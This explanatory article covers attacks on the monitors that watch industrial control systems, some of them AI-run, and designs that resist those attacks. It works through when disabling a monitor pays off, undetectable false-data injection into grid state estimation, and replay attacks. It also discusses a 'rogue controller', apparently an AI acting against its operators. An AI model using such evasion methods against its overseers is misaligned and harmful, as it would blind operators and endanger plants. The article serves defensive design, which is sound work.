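# Attacks on the systems that monitor AI-managed infrastructure, and designs that withstand them

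## Control systems, the software that watches them, and where AI comes in

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, such as power grid breakers, waterworks pumps or refinery valves. An OT error can lose data or money, as an office IT error can, but it can also wreck machinery or injure people. Plants therefore run monitors alongside the control software. A monitor is any system that observes the equipment or the network and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

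Operators rely on a monitor's alarms to decide when to intervene. An attacker who can stop the monitor from detecting a problem, reporting it or being believed gains time before anyone steps in. Security engineers call this suppression. Some companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) inside monitors, and some let it adjust equipment, so the controller being monitored may itself be the source of the problem.

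### From the sensor to the operator and back

The point where a wind farm joins the grid has most of the relevant parts in a small space. CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national computer-security teams, describes the usual Polish layout in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Cables carry current from the turbines to a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts. The site normally has no staff, and the distribution system operator, the company that runs the regional grid, monitors and controls it remotely.

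Suppose a sensor in the substation measures the voltage on the 110-kilovolt side. The reading goes to a field controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and moves switches, valves or pumps. In factories this is mostly a programmable logic controller (PLC), and at scattered sites like this one a remote terminal unit (RTU). The RTU shows the value on a local screen and sends it to the grid operator's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software through which people see and command many field controllers. Polish grid operators usually require this last stretch to run over a serial link, an older and simpler kind of connection than a modern network cable, because it makes it harder for an intruder in the substation to reach the grid operator's own network.

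The US standards institute NIST describes how a control centre monitors field equipment in its 2023 guide to OT security, which it began to revise in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). A central server requests data from each field controller at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. It stores the data, compares them with the permitted ranges and displays them on the operator's screen, or human-machine interface. Between requests, it also accepts urgent messages from alarm systems in the field.

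Commands follow the same path in reverse. The operator enters a command to open a breaker or a new target value (a set point), and the server passes it to the field controller, which drives the actuator (the breaker, valve or motor that does the physical work). The field controller can often then hold the set point on its own by repeatedly comparing it with the measurement and correcting the difference, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. Much of a plant therefore keeps running when the link to the control room fails. But the operators then face loss of view, meaning they can no longer see the true state of the equipment, and loss of control, meaning they can no longer command it. Grid operators suffered both when intruders damaged the RTUs of Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, although the farms kept generating.

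Some faults develop too fast for anyone in a control room to respond. A protection relay in the substation uses its own local program to detect a short circuit and isolate the faulty section without waiting for instructions. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants have a more elaborate counterpart, the safety system (formally, safety instrumented system). It has its own sensors, logic unit and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system. NIST notes that some newer products connect the two so that safety data can flow to the control system, but an intruder might also use that connection.

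Maintenance staff also need remote access. At the Polish substations, they connect through a single device that combines a firewall, which blocks traffic outside a permitted list, with a gateway for encrypted remote connections. Anyone who holds the administrator account on that device can rewrite its rules and open a path to every part of the local network. The device is part of the control plane, the set of accounts, software and links through which someone can configure or command many devices at once. Other examples are the workstation from which engineers reprogram field controllers and the directory server that distributes settings to a company's office computers.

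The control plane matters because it can be used to undo the precautions that engineers take against ordinary breakdowns. SCADA systems usually have a spare for everything important, up to a second control centre, but NIST warns that this redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Two servers rarely break down by chance at the same time, but if they share an administrator password, an attacker who has it can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event defeats several layers of protection. NIST recommends defence in depth, which means arranging several protective layers so that the failure of one does little damage to the whole.

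### What the monitors can detect

Monitors differ in the evidence they work from, and each kind has its own blind area.

Process monitors check measurements from the plant, such as temperature and flow. The simplest is a SCADA alarm that sounds when a temperature leaves its permitted range. More refined monitors compare readings from several sensors with a model of the plant and raise an alarm if, for example, a pump draws more power while the flow stays the same. A process monitor can detect an overheating transformer whatever the cause, but it cannot distinguish a worn-out fan from a malicious command. It also depends entirely on sensor readings, which someone may have falsified.

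A network intrusion detection system copies the messages on a network and searches them for known attack patterns or unusual traffic, such as commands to the RTU from a laptop that has never contacted it before. Searching for unusual traffic works fairly well on control networks because the same machines exchange the same kinds of message at regular intervals. But the system misses traffic that bypasses its listening point, for instance when a technician plugs directly into a controller. A harmful command that comes from the right machine in the right format also looks much like a harmless one.

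The third kind watches the computers themselves. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on each computer, monitors its programs and can stop them. In December 2025, it blocked data-destroying software at a Polish heat and power plant after the intruders had obtained privileged accounts. Computers also keep logs of logins, program starts and settings changes, which investigators use to reconstruct what happened. An intruder who wipes a device also erases any log stored only there, which is one reason to collect copies centrally.

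EDR suits servers and operator workstations with a standard operating system, but many field controllers have neither the spare computing power nor the software to run it. NIST recommends antivirus and file-checking programs in OT only "where technically feasible". The machines that control the equipment therefore often have the least protection of this kind, and defenders must rely on monitoring network traffic and the behaviour of the physical process instead.

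### AI at each level of the network

Engineers commonly divide industrial networks into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from sensors at the bottom to business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) uses the model to show where AI fits in these networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance jointly with other agencies, nine in all from seven countries. The table condenses their examples.

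| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Mainly a source of data for training models and finding deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Small ready-trained models in some newer devices, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
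| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

At level 3 and below, AI is typically predictive machine learning, a model that has learned from past measurements to forecast a value or classify a condition. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are typically found at level 4 and above, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The agencies say the list of where AI fits includes both established and potential uses, so it can't be used to estimate how many plants have AI.

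They also define AI very broadly, including the fixed logic of ordinary PLC programs and one class of safety instrumented system, neither of which learns. Most of their advice, though, concerns machine learning, language models and agents. They warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can invent plausible falsehoods.

The bottom row includes AI that searches OT and IT data together for signs of attack. It needs both kinds of data in one place, on or near the business network. CISA points out that a central store of operational data is itself a risk, because an intruder can use it to plan a more precise attack. An intruder who reached that one system could also interfere with the monitoring of both networks.

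### Advising, watching and acting

The damage a wrong AI output can do depends much more on how the output is used than on the level at which the AI system sits. CISA distinguishes passive AI, whose recommendations people consider, from active AI, which directly influences control.

The most cautious use of AI is to advise operators. In *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, Emerson advertises an assistant inside its control platform that offers guidance and troubleshooting help at power stations and water works. AI for grid control rooms is at an earlier stage. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate AI that would help operators during storms, wildfires and attacks. The tools combine machine learning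 with explicit knowledge of grid physics, partly to reduce the number of answers that language models make up. A researcher on the project describes the aim as augmenting human oversight.

People act on an AI monitoring system's alarms, or on their absence, even though the system does not directly control the equipment. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. CISA warns that false alarms from such systems can lead to needless shutdowns and wear down operators' attention. A missed problem may be worse, because operators who depend on the AI can miss whatever it misses and may have lost the practice they need to run the plant by hand.

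AI that acts on equipment directly is rarer, and the best-described case involves only two valves on one purification tower. The tower is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, which makes raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. A model now does this. ENEOS and the control-system maker Yokogawa trained it on a simulator they had built from plant data, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's proposals and typed the acceptable ones into the control system by hand, before the model began controlling the valves directly.

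Fixed rules limit the AI model's settings, the older alarms and automatic interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the model off and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said. By his account, it ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification, has since worked for more than four years, and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article about a talk at Yokogawa's own conference, and they do not measure resistance to attack. The article does not specify whether the fixed rules run on hardware that the model's computer cannot reach, which may be the most important question for security.

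The larger case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents directly control the removal of acid gases, a core process of the plant. The company introduced the agents in three phases, again after training on a simulator, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. First results show 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases), about 5% less electricity and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation is still under way. Yokogawa does not state which settings the agents may change or how far. The customer wanted fewer interventions, but they also give operators fewer occasions to notice a problem, and CISA cautions that with active AI a problem can escalate before anyone is aware of it.

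### Outsider, insider and controller

Harm to a plant like these can come from three directions, and the monitors are not equally good against all of them.

An outsider starts with no legitimate access, so to reach the equipment they have to get past the firewall, steal an account or corrupt a supplier's product. Most of those steps leave traces in network traffic or on computers, and intrusion detection and EDR exist chiefly to catch this kind of attacker. An insider, such as an employee or a contractor, already has an account and knows the plant. The log shows a valid user doing roughly what such users do, so a monitor that looks for intruders misses the insider. It can miss an outsider with a stolen password for the same reason.

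The remaining adversary is a rogue controller, one that acts against its operators' instructions because of a fault, a hijacking or its own behaviour, whether it is human-written or AI. A fault can develop gradually. CISA describes how a model loses accuracy as the plant drifts away from the conditions in its training data. Problems can also arise from interactions between operators. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, RAND's researchers found that the grid's performance began to slip as more operators used AI, because those without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves.

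Hijacking and misbehaviour are a greater concern with AI agents built on language models. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes these agents as able to plan, decide and act without human intervention. The same guidance, published in Australia as ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers risks from an agent's behaviour separately from those caused by excessive privileges and poor configuration. The model at Yokkaichi sets two valves, whereas an agent on a business network works through accounts and software tools, and if its owner has given it access to the security console, it can access the alarms too.

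A rogue controller does not have to break in, and it sends its commands from the expected machine, under the expected account and in the expected format. Network and computer monitors therefore detect little that is unusual. Detection then depends mostly on process monitors, and protection on relays and safety systems, provided they take their own measurements and the controller cannot change their settings.

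## Why an attacker would go for the monitor first

The hostile insider is an old problem in computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that a user would write a program to reach files they weren't cleared to see. Locks and guards could not prevent this, since the user already had an account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor and set three requirements for it. Most plant monitoring software today fails to meet at least one of them, and an attacker can exploit each failure.

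### Three requirements from 1972

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list works like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. If the relevant cell doesn't contain the right permission, the attempt fails.

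Anderson required this mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. If someone can alter the mechanism, its decisions can't be trusted. Any program that can run without it becomes part of the security system and must meet the same requirements. If the mechanism can't be checked completely, nobody knows whether it works in every case.

He then applied the requirements to a Honeywell operating system of the time, which failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system's own code, even when that code was working on the user's behalf. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it. Anderson did not think that such teams could ever prove a system secure,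 because if they fail to get in, he wrote, its security is still unknown.

NIST's catalogue of security controls still contains the Air Force project's requirements almost word for word, in an entry reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-25 Reference Monitor*. They fit the monitors in a plant only by analogy, because a reference monitor blocks a forbidden action, while an intrusion detector or a process alarm usually just reports one. But the reasons for the requirements still apply, because if someone can alter or bypass an alarm system, operators can conclude very little from the absence of an alarm.

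EDR has trouble with all three. It runs on the computer it protects, so an intruder who gains full control of that computer may be able to stop it. Anyone who takes over its central console may be able to switch it off on every machine. It also does not cover everything. Google Cloud describes how the intruder group UNC3944 worked in the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. EDR often has little or no visibility into that layer, so the group could bypass it without turning it off. Size is also a problem. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explains that size matters most in software with full privileges, because every part of a program that may touch everything has to be correct. Anderson considered operating systems of 100,000 instructions practically impossible to validate, and modern security software is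 not small either.

A network monitor that only listens to copied traffic is harder to tamper with, but it fails the second requirement whenever traffic bypasses its listening point. Monitors built on machine learning do badly on the third requirement because nobody can read their learned settings as a list of rules and check them case by case. A protection relay with its own sensor and a short, fixed program is probably the closest thing in a plant to what Anderson wanted, as long as nobody can change its settings over the network.

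### Overload, crash, subterfuge and discredit

Vern Paxson worked out what attacks on a monitor look like in practice while building Bro, which watched the link between the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the internet. One of his design requirements was "The monitor will be attacked." In *Bro*, his paper on the system, he assumed that attackers would eventually know the monitor's methods and have its source code. Attackers do study such products. The security company Huntress, for example, watched one attacker at work because he had installed its monitoring software on his own computer.

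The first version of the Bro paper (Paxson, 1998) sorted attacks on the monitor into overload, crash and subterfuge attacks.

In an overload attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the monitor can process and starts the real intrusion while the monitor is losing data. The attacker cannot be sure that the monitor will lose the data that would reveal the intrusion, and Paxson advised defenders to preserve this uncertainty by keeping the monitor's capacity and usual load secret. An overloaded monitor can also skip less important traffic, but an attacker who knows what it skips can hide the intrusion there. Bro counted the packets (small units of network data) it had lost, so staff could at least tell when it was falling behind.

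A crash attack stops the monitor by triggering a programming error or by using up its memory or disk space. Careful coding prevents some of these crashes. For the others, Paxson gave Bro a watchdog timer that shut the program down if it got stuck. The script that ran Bro logged any unexpected exit and started a simple traffic recorder instead, so the attacker would escape immediate detection but leave a record. A short gap remained before the recorder started, and Paxson suggested closing it with a second machine that records the same traffic all the time.

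In a subterfuge attack, the monitor keeps running but is misled. The attacker finds traffic that the monitor interprets differently from the computer that receives it, so that a harmful message looks harmless. Paxson considered these attacks the hardest to defend against, because a successful one leaves no trace. Bro raised an alarm when a computer sent the same stretch of data twice with different contents, and in some cases it analysed several possible interpretations in parallel. But faulty computers also send contradictory data, and Bro's anomaly file had several thousand entries on a typical day. The equivalent attack on a process monitor is to falsify sensor data.

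In his talk *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time*, Paxson (2003) added a fourth class, "discredit", in which the attacker sets off so many false alarms that staff stop believing the monitor. He proposed filtering alarms flexibly and editing the rules that produce them. Filtering has the same weakness as skipping traffic under load, since an attacker can safely set off any alarm that staff have filtered out. Paxson also proposed another defence against subterfuge, a device in the traffic's path that removes ambiguities before the traffic reaches its destination. He warned that if a monitor learns what is normal, an attacker can train it to accept attacks as normal. This applies directly to the machine-learning monitors now entering plants.

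Paxson assumed that an attacker controls only one end of any connection, so his network monitor, Bro, could use the uncompromised computer's replies to work out what it had really received. That assumption may not hold in a plant, where an intruder could control both the engineers' workstation and the field controller. Paxson thought almost nothing was lost by ignoring this case, because two compromised computers can disguise their messages so well that a network monitor is unlikely to detect them anyway. In a plant, however, the equipment still has to move, and a process monitor with uncompromised sensors can detect that movement.

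### To blind the monitor, read it or use its powers

*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a summary of NIST's advice, says that some attackers target a monitor to prevent detection, while others want the information it holds, such as how computers are configured and which known weaknesses they have. The advice is old, but NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) is still the final version. NIST released a draft revision for public comment in 2012 but never finalised it, and later retired the draft.

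A monitor collects much of the information an intruder would otherwise have to gather step by step. Paxson noted in 2003 that someone listening to a network link could reconstruct entire conversations between two computers as they happened, because most traffic was unencrypted. Encryption has since become far more common on the internet, but a monitor on a control network may still record which machine commands which field controller and what normal operation looks like. An intruder who wants to imitate normal operation later has a strong reason to keep such a monitor running.

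The third motive is to use the monitor's privileges. Bro could cut a connection or make the laboratory's router block an outside address. The laboratory used this to stop 40 to 70 scans a day, in which outsiders probed its computers for weak points. When the blocking failed, the average time to a break-in was four hours. But an attacker can turn such powers against the owner. Paxson credits Ptacek and Newsham with describing attacks that make a monitor disrupt legitimate traffic. In a plant, a monitor that wrongly cuts the link between the SCADA server and the field controllers would cause loss of view and loss of control.

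Remote support tools offer attackers even more, because they are built to let staff watch and operate other people's computers. Microsoft reports that in early 2025 attackers exploited flaws in two of them, BeyondTrust Remote Support and SimpleHelp. The SimpleHelp flaws let attackers who had not logged in gain higher privileges, copy data out and leave a hidden way back in. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, intruders used the same approach on a larger scale, reaching customers through an update to network-monitoring software.

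An alarm that sounds when the monitor goes quiet helps only against an attacker who wants to blind it. An attacker who wants its data or privileges will try to keep it working. Storing less data in the monitor and giving it fewer privileges helps more against these attackers, though a monitor that can't block anything also stops fewer attacks.

### When disabling the monitor pays

Whether blinding the monitor is worth the risk depends on how likely someone is to notice. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

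Suppose an intruder needs ten steps to reach the goal, and the monitor gives staff a 20% chance of noticing each one. The chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Now suppose the intruder disables the monitor first. Staff have a 40% chance of noticing this, but if they miss it, they won't notice any of the later steps. The intruder's chance of success rises to 60%, more than five times as high.

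An alarm that goes off when the monitor falls silent can make disabling the monitor a worse choice for an intruder than leaving it running. Suppose that, with this alarm, staff notice the disabling 95% of the time, either from the act itself or from the silence after it. The intruder's chance of going unnoticed is then 0.05, less than half of what it would be with the monitor running.

The break-even point lies where both methods work equally well. Call the chance of noticing each step p, the number of steps n, and the total chance of noticing the disabling d. Then the intruder gains by disabling the monitor as long as

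1 − d > (1 − p)^n, or d < 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With ten steps and p = 0.2, the limit is about 0.89. If staff already have a 40% chance of noticing the act, the alarm on silence has to catch about 82% of the remaining cases to reach that limit. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Chance of noticing each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
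| 2% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The better a monitor detects intruders, the more they gain by disabling it. Suppose a plant raises its monitor's chance of detecting an intruder from 5% to 20% per step, but still notices a disabled monitor only 40% of the time. An intruder who tries to evade the weaker monitor for ten steps succeeds about 60% of the time. An intruder who disables the better monitor succeeds just as often, so the upgrade makes the plant almost no safer.

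The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them favour the attacker:

- The intruder can reach the monitor at once. If four of the ten steps have to come first, the chance of success with disabling is about 0.25 instead of 0.6. That is still more than twice 0.11, but "first" then means as soon as the intruder can get there.
- Nothing else is watching. If a second monitor still gives staff a 10% chance of noticing each of the ten steps, the chance is about 0.21.
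- The chances of noticing are independent from one step to the next. In reality a monitor often has a blind area that covers a whole route. Suppose that on half of all routes it detects nothing and on the other half staff notice each step 40% of the time. The average is still 20%, but an intruder who picks a route at random and leaves the monitor alone now succeeds about half the time, and one who knows the blind area has no reason to touch it.
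- Noticing one step is enough to stop the attack. At an unstaffed substation it may take hours for anyone to act, and an intruder who needs only minutes may not care about an alarm.

### Why not simply hide?

Many intruders never disable anything, and the same formula explains why. If an attack takes ten steps and staff would notice the monitor being disabled 40% of the time, hiding works better as long as they have less than about a 5% chance of noticing each step. At a 2% chance per step, hiding succeeds about 82% of the time.

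Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, tries to stay hidden. According to Huntress' *Calm In The Storm*, it mostly avoids malware and uses commands built into the operating system, ordinary administrators' tools and remote-management software. It also routes its traffic through the compromised equipment of third parties. These methods make the group hard to detect, but Huntress describes the operations as complex. Hiding this way takes patience and skill, so a group that lacks either may prefer to switch the monitor off.

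MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, used to list hiding and disabling defences together as "Defense Evasion". MITRE split this category in two in April for office and other enterprise systems, according to its *Updates* (2026). The security vendor D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that "Stealth" now covers hiding within legitimate behaviour, while "Defense Impairment" covers disabling or weakening the defences. The new categories make it easier to count the two separately, but they don't show which is more common.

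The objection is weakest at the end of an attack, when the intruder has to do something conspicuous. Airbus Protect (2026) investigated a July 2025 intrusion in which the attackers named a new privileged account to look like part of the backup system. The disguise was good enough for them to copy a large amount of sensitive data. They also intended to encrypt the victim's files for ransom, but the EDR monitor was still working and triggered the isolation of affected systems before they could start.

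A physical attack has the same problem, because tripped breakers and stopped pumps are hard to disguise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff have a 2% chance of noticing each of nine quiet steps but a 90% chance of noticing the tenth in time to stop it. An attacker who hides throughout then succeeds about 8% of the time. Disabling the monitor at the start would work 60% of the time if the outage drew no further attention, but staff are more likely to notice an outage the longer it lasts. If they have a 10% chance of noticing it during each step that follows, disabling the monitor at the start works about 21% of the time, and disabling it just before the last step works about 45% of the time. An intruder may therefore hide for months and attack the monitor only in the final minutes.

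On a control network, an unfamiliar laptop stands out more than it would in an office, but commands from the operators' workstation or a rogue controller look normal. EDR and network intrusion detection would probably miss those commands, so an attacker in either position has little to gain from disabling them. The most valuable target is then the process monitor, along with the sensor readings it depends on.

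## What a monitor can detect when its sensor data may be false

A process monitor can check whether its sensor readings are consistent with each other and with the physics of the plant, but it usually can't tell whether a single reading is true. Grid control centres have run such checks for decades, originally to find broken meters. A defender can use the mathematics behind the checks to work out which false readings they miss, and so which sensors need protection.

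### Comparing readings with an estimate

A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid. It collects power readings from many meters and uses them to calculate the grid's state, a shorter list of values from which all the others follow. Engineers call this state estimation, and they use the result to work out, for example, whether the grid would survive the loss of a generator. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual simplified model:

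z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown state values. H is a table of numbers used to calculate what each meter should read in any given state. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. The term e is the list of small errors in the meter readings.

There are more meters than unknowns, so normally no state fits all the readings exactly. The control centre picks the estimate x̂ that fits best, calculates what each meter should have read (Hx̂) and subtracts this from the actual reading to get the residual, z − Hx̂. The monitor squares the residuals of all the meters, adds them up, takes the square root and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

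Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same flow, whose true value is 100. The flow is the only unknown, and its best estimate is the average of the three readings. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 20 to some of the readings, ignoring ordinary meter errors.

| Falsified meters | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One | 120, 100, 100 | 106.7 | 16.3 |
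| Two | 120, 120, 100 | 113.3 | 16.3 |
| Three | 120, 120, 120 | 120 | 0 |

When all three meters read 20 too high, they agree and the residual is zero. If one meter still reads the correct value of 100, the estimate is 113.3. The two false readings are 6.7 above the estimate and the correct one is 13.3 below it, so the residual is about 16.3, which can trigger the alarm.

Whether it does depends on the threshold. If the ordinary errors of each meter have a standard deviation of 2 and the operators accept a false alarm in 1% of tests, the threshold is about 6.1, far below 16.3. But an attacker who changes one meter by less than about 7 will often escape notice. Accepting false alarms in 5% of tests lowers that limit to about 6, but a test that runs every minute then produces 72 false alarms a day instead of 14. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues,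 2025) describes the threshold as a compromise between false alarms and the damage a hidden attack can do. It also lists detectors that combine residuals over time. For example, if the attacker changes a meter by a constant amount, averaging ten readings from each meter would lower the limit from about 7 to a little over 2, but the alarm would come later.

### Falsifications that leave the residual unchanged

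The last row of the table is a simple case of a general result. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by some amount c can change each reading by exactly what that meter would show if the state had really moved by c. In the notation above, the falsification is a = Hc. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before the attack. In the three-meter example, c is 20 and Hc adds 20 to every meter.

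Grid engineers already had methods for finding several bad meters with related errors. But Liu and colleagues pointed out that these methods all used the same residual to detect errors, so this kind of falsification evaded them all. The attacker has to know H and be able to change the right readings. The researchers considered both difficult but warned against assuming that nobody could manage it.

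In simulations on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (the junctions where lines meet), an attacker who could choose which meters to falsify needed only four in every grid, even the largest, which has 1,122 meters. Most meter readings depend on only a few neighbouring state values, so a handful of false readings can be consistent with one another without conflicting with the rest. An attacker with access to a random selection of meters needed far more, about 40% of those in the largest grid, to be almost certain of success. Protecting most of the meters may therefore achieve little if the few left unprotected are neighbours.

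Even when the alarm sounds, the monitor may identify the wrong meter as false. A traditional procedure removes the reading with the largest residual and repeats the test. With two false meters in the example, the largest residual belongs to the correct meter, so the procedure would discard that reading and accept a flow of 120. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows that a monitor can always identify which k points an attacker has compromised if and only if no attack on 2k or fewer points can escape detection. In the example, an undetectable attack requires three false meters, so the monitor can always identify one false meter but not always two.

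### How many meters to protect

Extra meters don't solve the problem by themselves. The three-meter example has three equations, one for each reading, but four unknowns, which are the true flow and the possible falsification of each reading. A fourth meter adds one equation but also one unknown. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither more sensors nor longer records help as long as the attacker could have falsified any of them.

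Researchers usually assume that the attacker has reached only a few sensors, since the sensors are far apart and attackers have limited resources. The monitor can then look for the explanation for its data that requires the fewest false readings. But this assumption is risky if all the sensors report through one gateway or use the same password.

A defender who can protect some of the meters doesn't need the assumption. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 of the m meters can always construct a hidden falsification. The defender must therefore protect at least n meters, one for each unknown state value. Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting a set of "basic measurements", n readings that together determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A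 falsification that leaves all n readings unchanged can't correspond to any change of state, so it must show up in the residual.

One protected meter is enough in the three-meter example. The 14-bus test grid needs 13 of its 54 meters protected, and the 300-bus test grid needs 299 of its 1,122, about a quarter in both cases.

The protected meters also have to be in the right places. Suppose three meters measure one flow and two others measure a second, unrelated flow. There are two unknowns, so two protected meters are enough if there is one on each flow. If both are on the first flow, an attacker can falsify both meters on the second without leaving a residual. Choosing which meters to protect is much harder in a real grid, because there are more than a trillion ways to pick 13 meters out of 54. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes a fast method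 that selects the meters step by step, and a similar method for placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

In all these results, a protected reading is one that nobody can change anywhere between the sensor and the estimator. A locked meter cabinet isn't enough if the reading then passes through a gateway that the attacker controls.

### Following the plant over time

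The residual test above is what Pasqualetti and colleagues call a static monitor, because it considers each moment separately. A dynamic monitor also checks the readings against a model of how the plant should change over time. Suppose a tank receives 10 cubic metres of water an hour and loses 8. If the level sensor reports a constant 50 cubic metres, the reading passes a simple range check. But the volume should rise by 2 cubic metres an hour, so a dynamic monitor soon detects the discrepancy, provided the flow readings are true.

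This can greatly reduce the number of sensors a defender has to protect. In the 14-bus test grid, a static monitor could miss an attack that changed as few as four meters. The researchers showed that a dynamic monitor with one trustworthy angle measurement would detect any falsification of the other readings, however many the attacker changed. The parts of the grid influence each other, so the way one angle changes over time is enough to calculate the state of the whole grid. But the calculation assumes an exact model and no measurement noise. In practice, distant parts of the grid may barely affect one sensor's readings, so relying on a single sensor would be unwise.

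Dynamic monitors can also detect interference with the equipment itself, which static monitors miss because the readings are still true and agree with each other. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found this advantage for power grids.

A monitor's ability to detect attacks still depends on where its sensors are. In a model grid with three generators, Pasqualetti and colleagues placed both sensors on the first generator and let an attacker disturb the grid at two other points. The attacker could make the second and third generators unstable while the first kept running normally, because both disturbances had to pass through the same point to reach the first generator and cancelled each other out there. Moving one sensor to another part of the grid prevented this cancellation, since the disturbances then reached the two sensors by separate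 routes. Some attacks could still stay hidden if the monitor had no information about the grid's initial state.

### Replayed readings and the hidden test signal

An attacker who doesn't understand the plant well enough to invent consistent readings can replay old ones. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, describes an attacker who records the sensors while the plant is running steadily, then plays the recording to the control system while interfering with the equipment. He compares this to intruders replaying old security camera footage. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, used this method. Because the recorded readings are genuine, they are consistent with each other, and in a plant that hardly changes they also pass many dynamic monitors.

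In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defense, now called watermarking, against attackers who replay recorded sensor readings. The control system adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings show a response to it. Replayed readings show the response to an earlier signal, so the check can detect them.

Suppose a pump normally delivers a flow of 100, and every minute the control system randomly sets the command to 99 or 101. The flow sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 2, so a single reading can't reveal the change. The monitor multiplies each change (+1 or −1) by the difference between the reading and 100, and averages the results. The average will be about 1 if the readings are live and about 0 if they are a recording, because the recorded flow is unrelated to the new changes. After 100 minutes, the average has a standard deviation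 of only about 0.2, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 will be wrong about one time in a hundred.

A signal twice as large works nearly as well in about a quarter of the time, but it also makes the flow vary twice as much. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, say that such countermeasures improve detection "by conceding control performance". *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem, in which engineers weigh faster detection against poorer control. A variation of 1% may not matter for a pump, but it may be too much for a process that has to hold a precise temperature.

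Some schemes reduce the signal's effect on control. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) mentions one that adds the signal only periodically, although the monitor then presumably can't detect a replay until the system next adds the signal. Other schemes avoid affecting control by marking the sensor readings instead of the commands and removing the mark before the controller uses the readings. But these may fail if the attacker can access the readings before the system marks them.

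### What no monitor can detect

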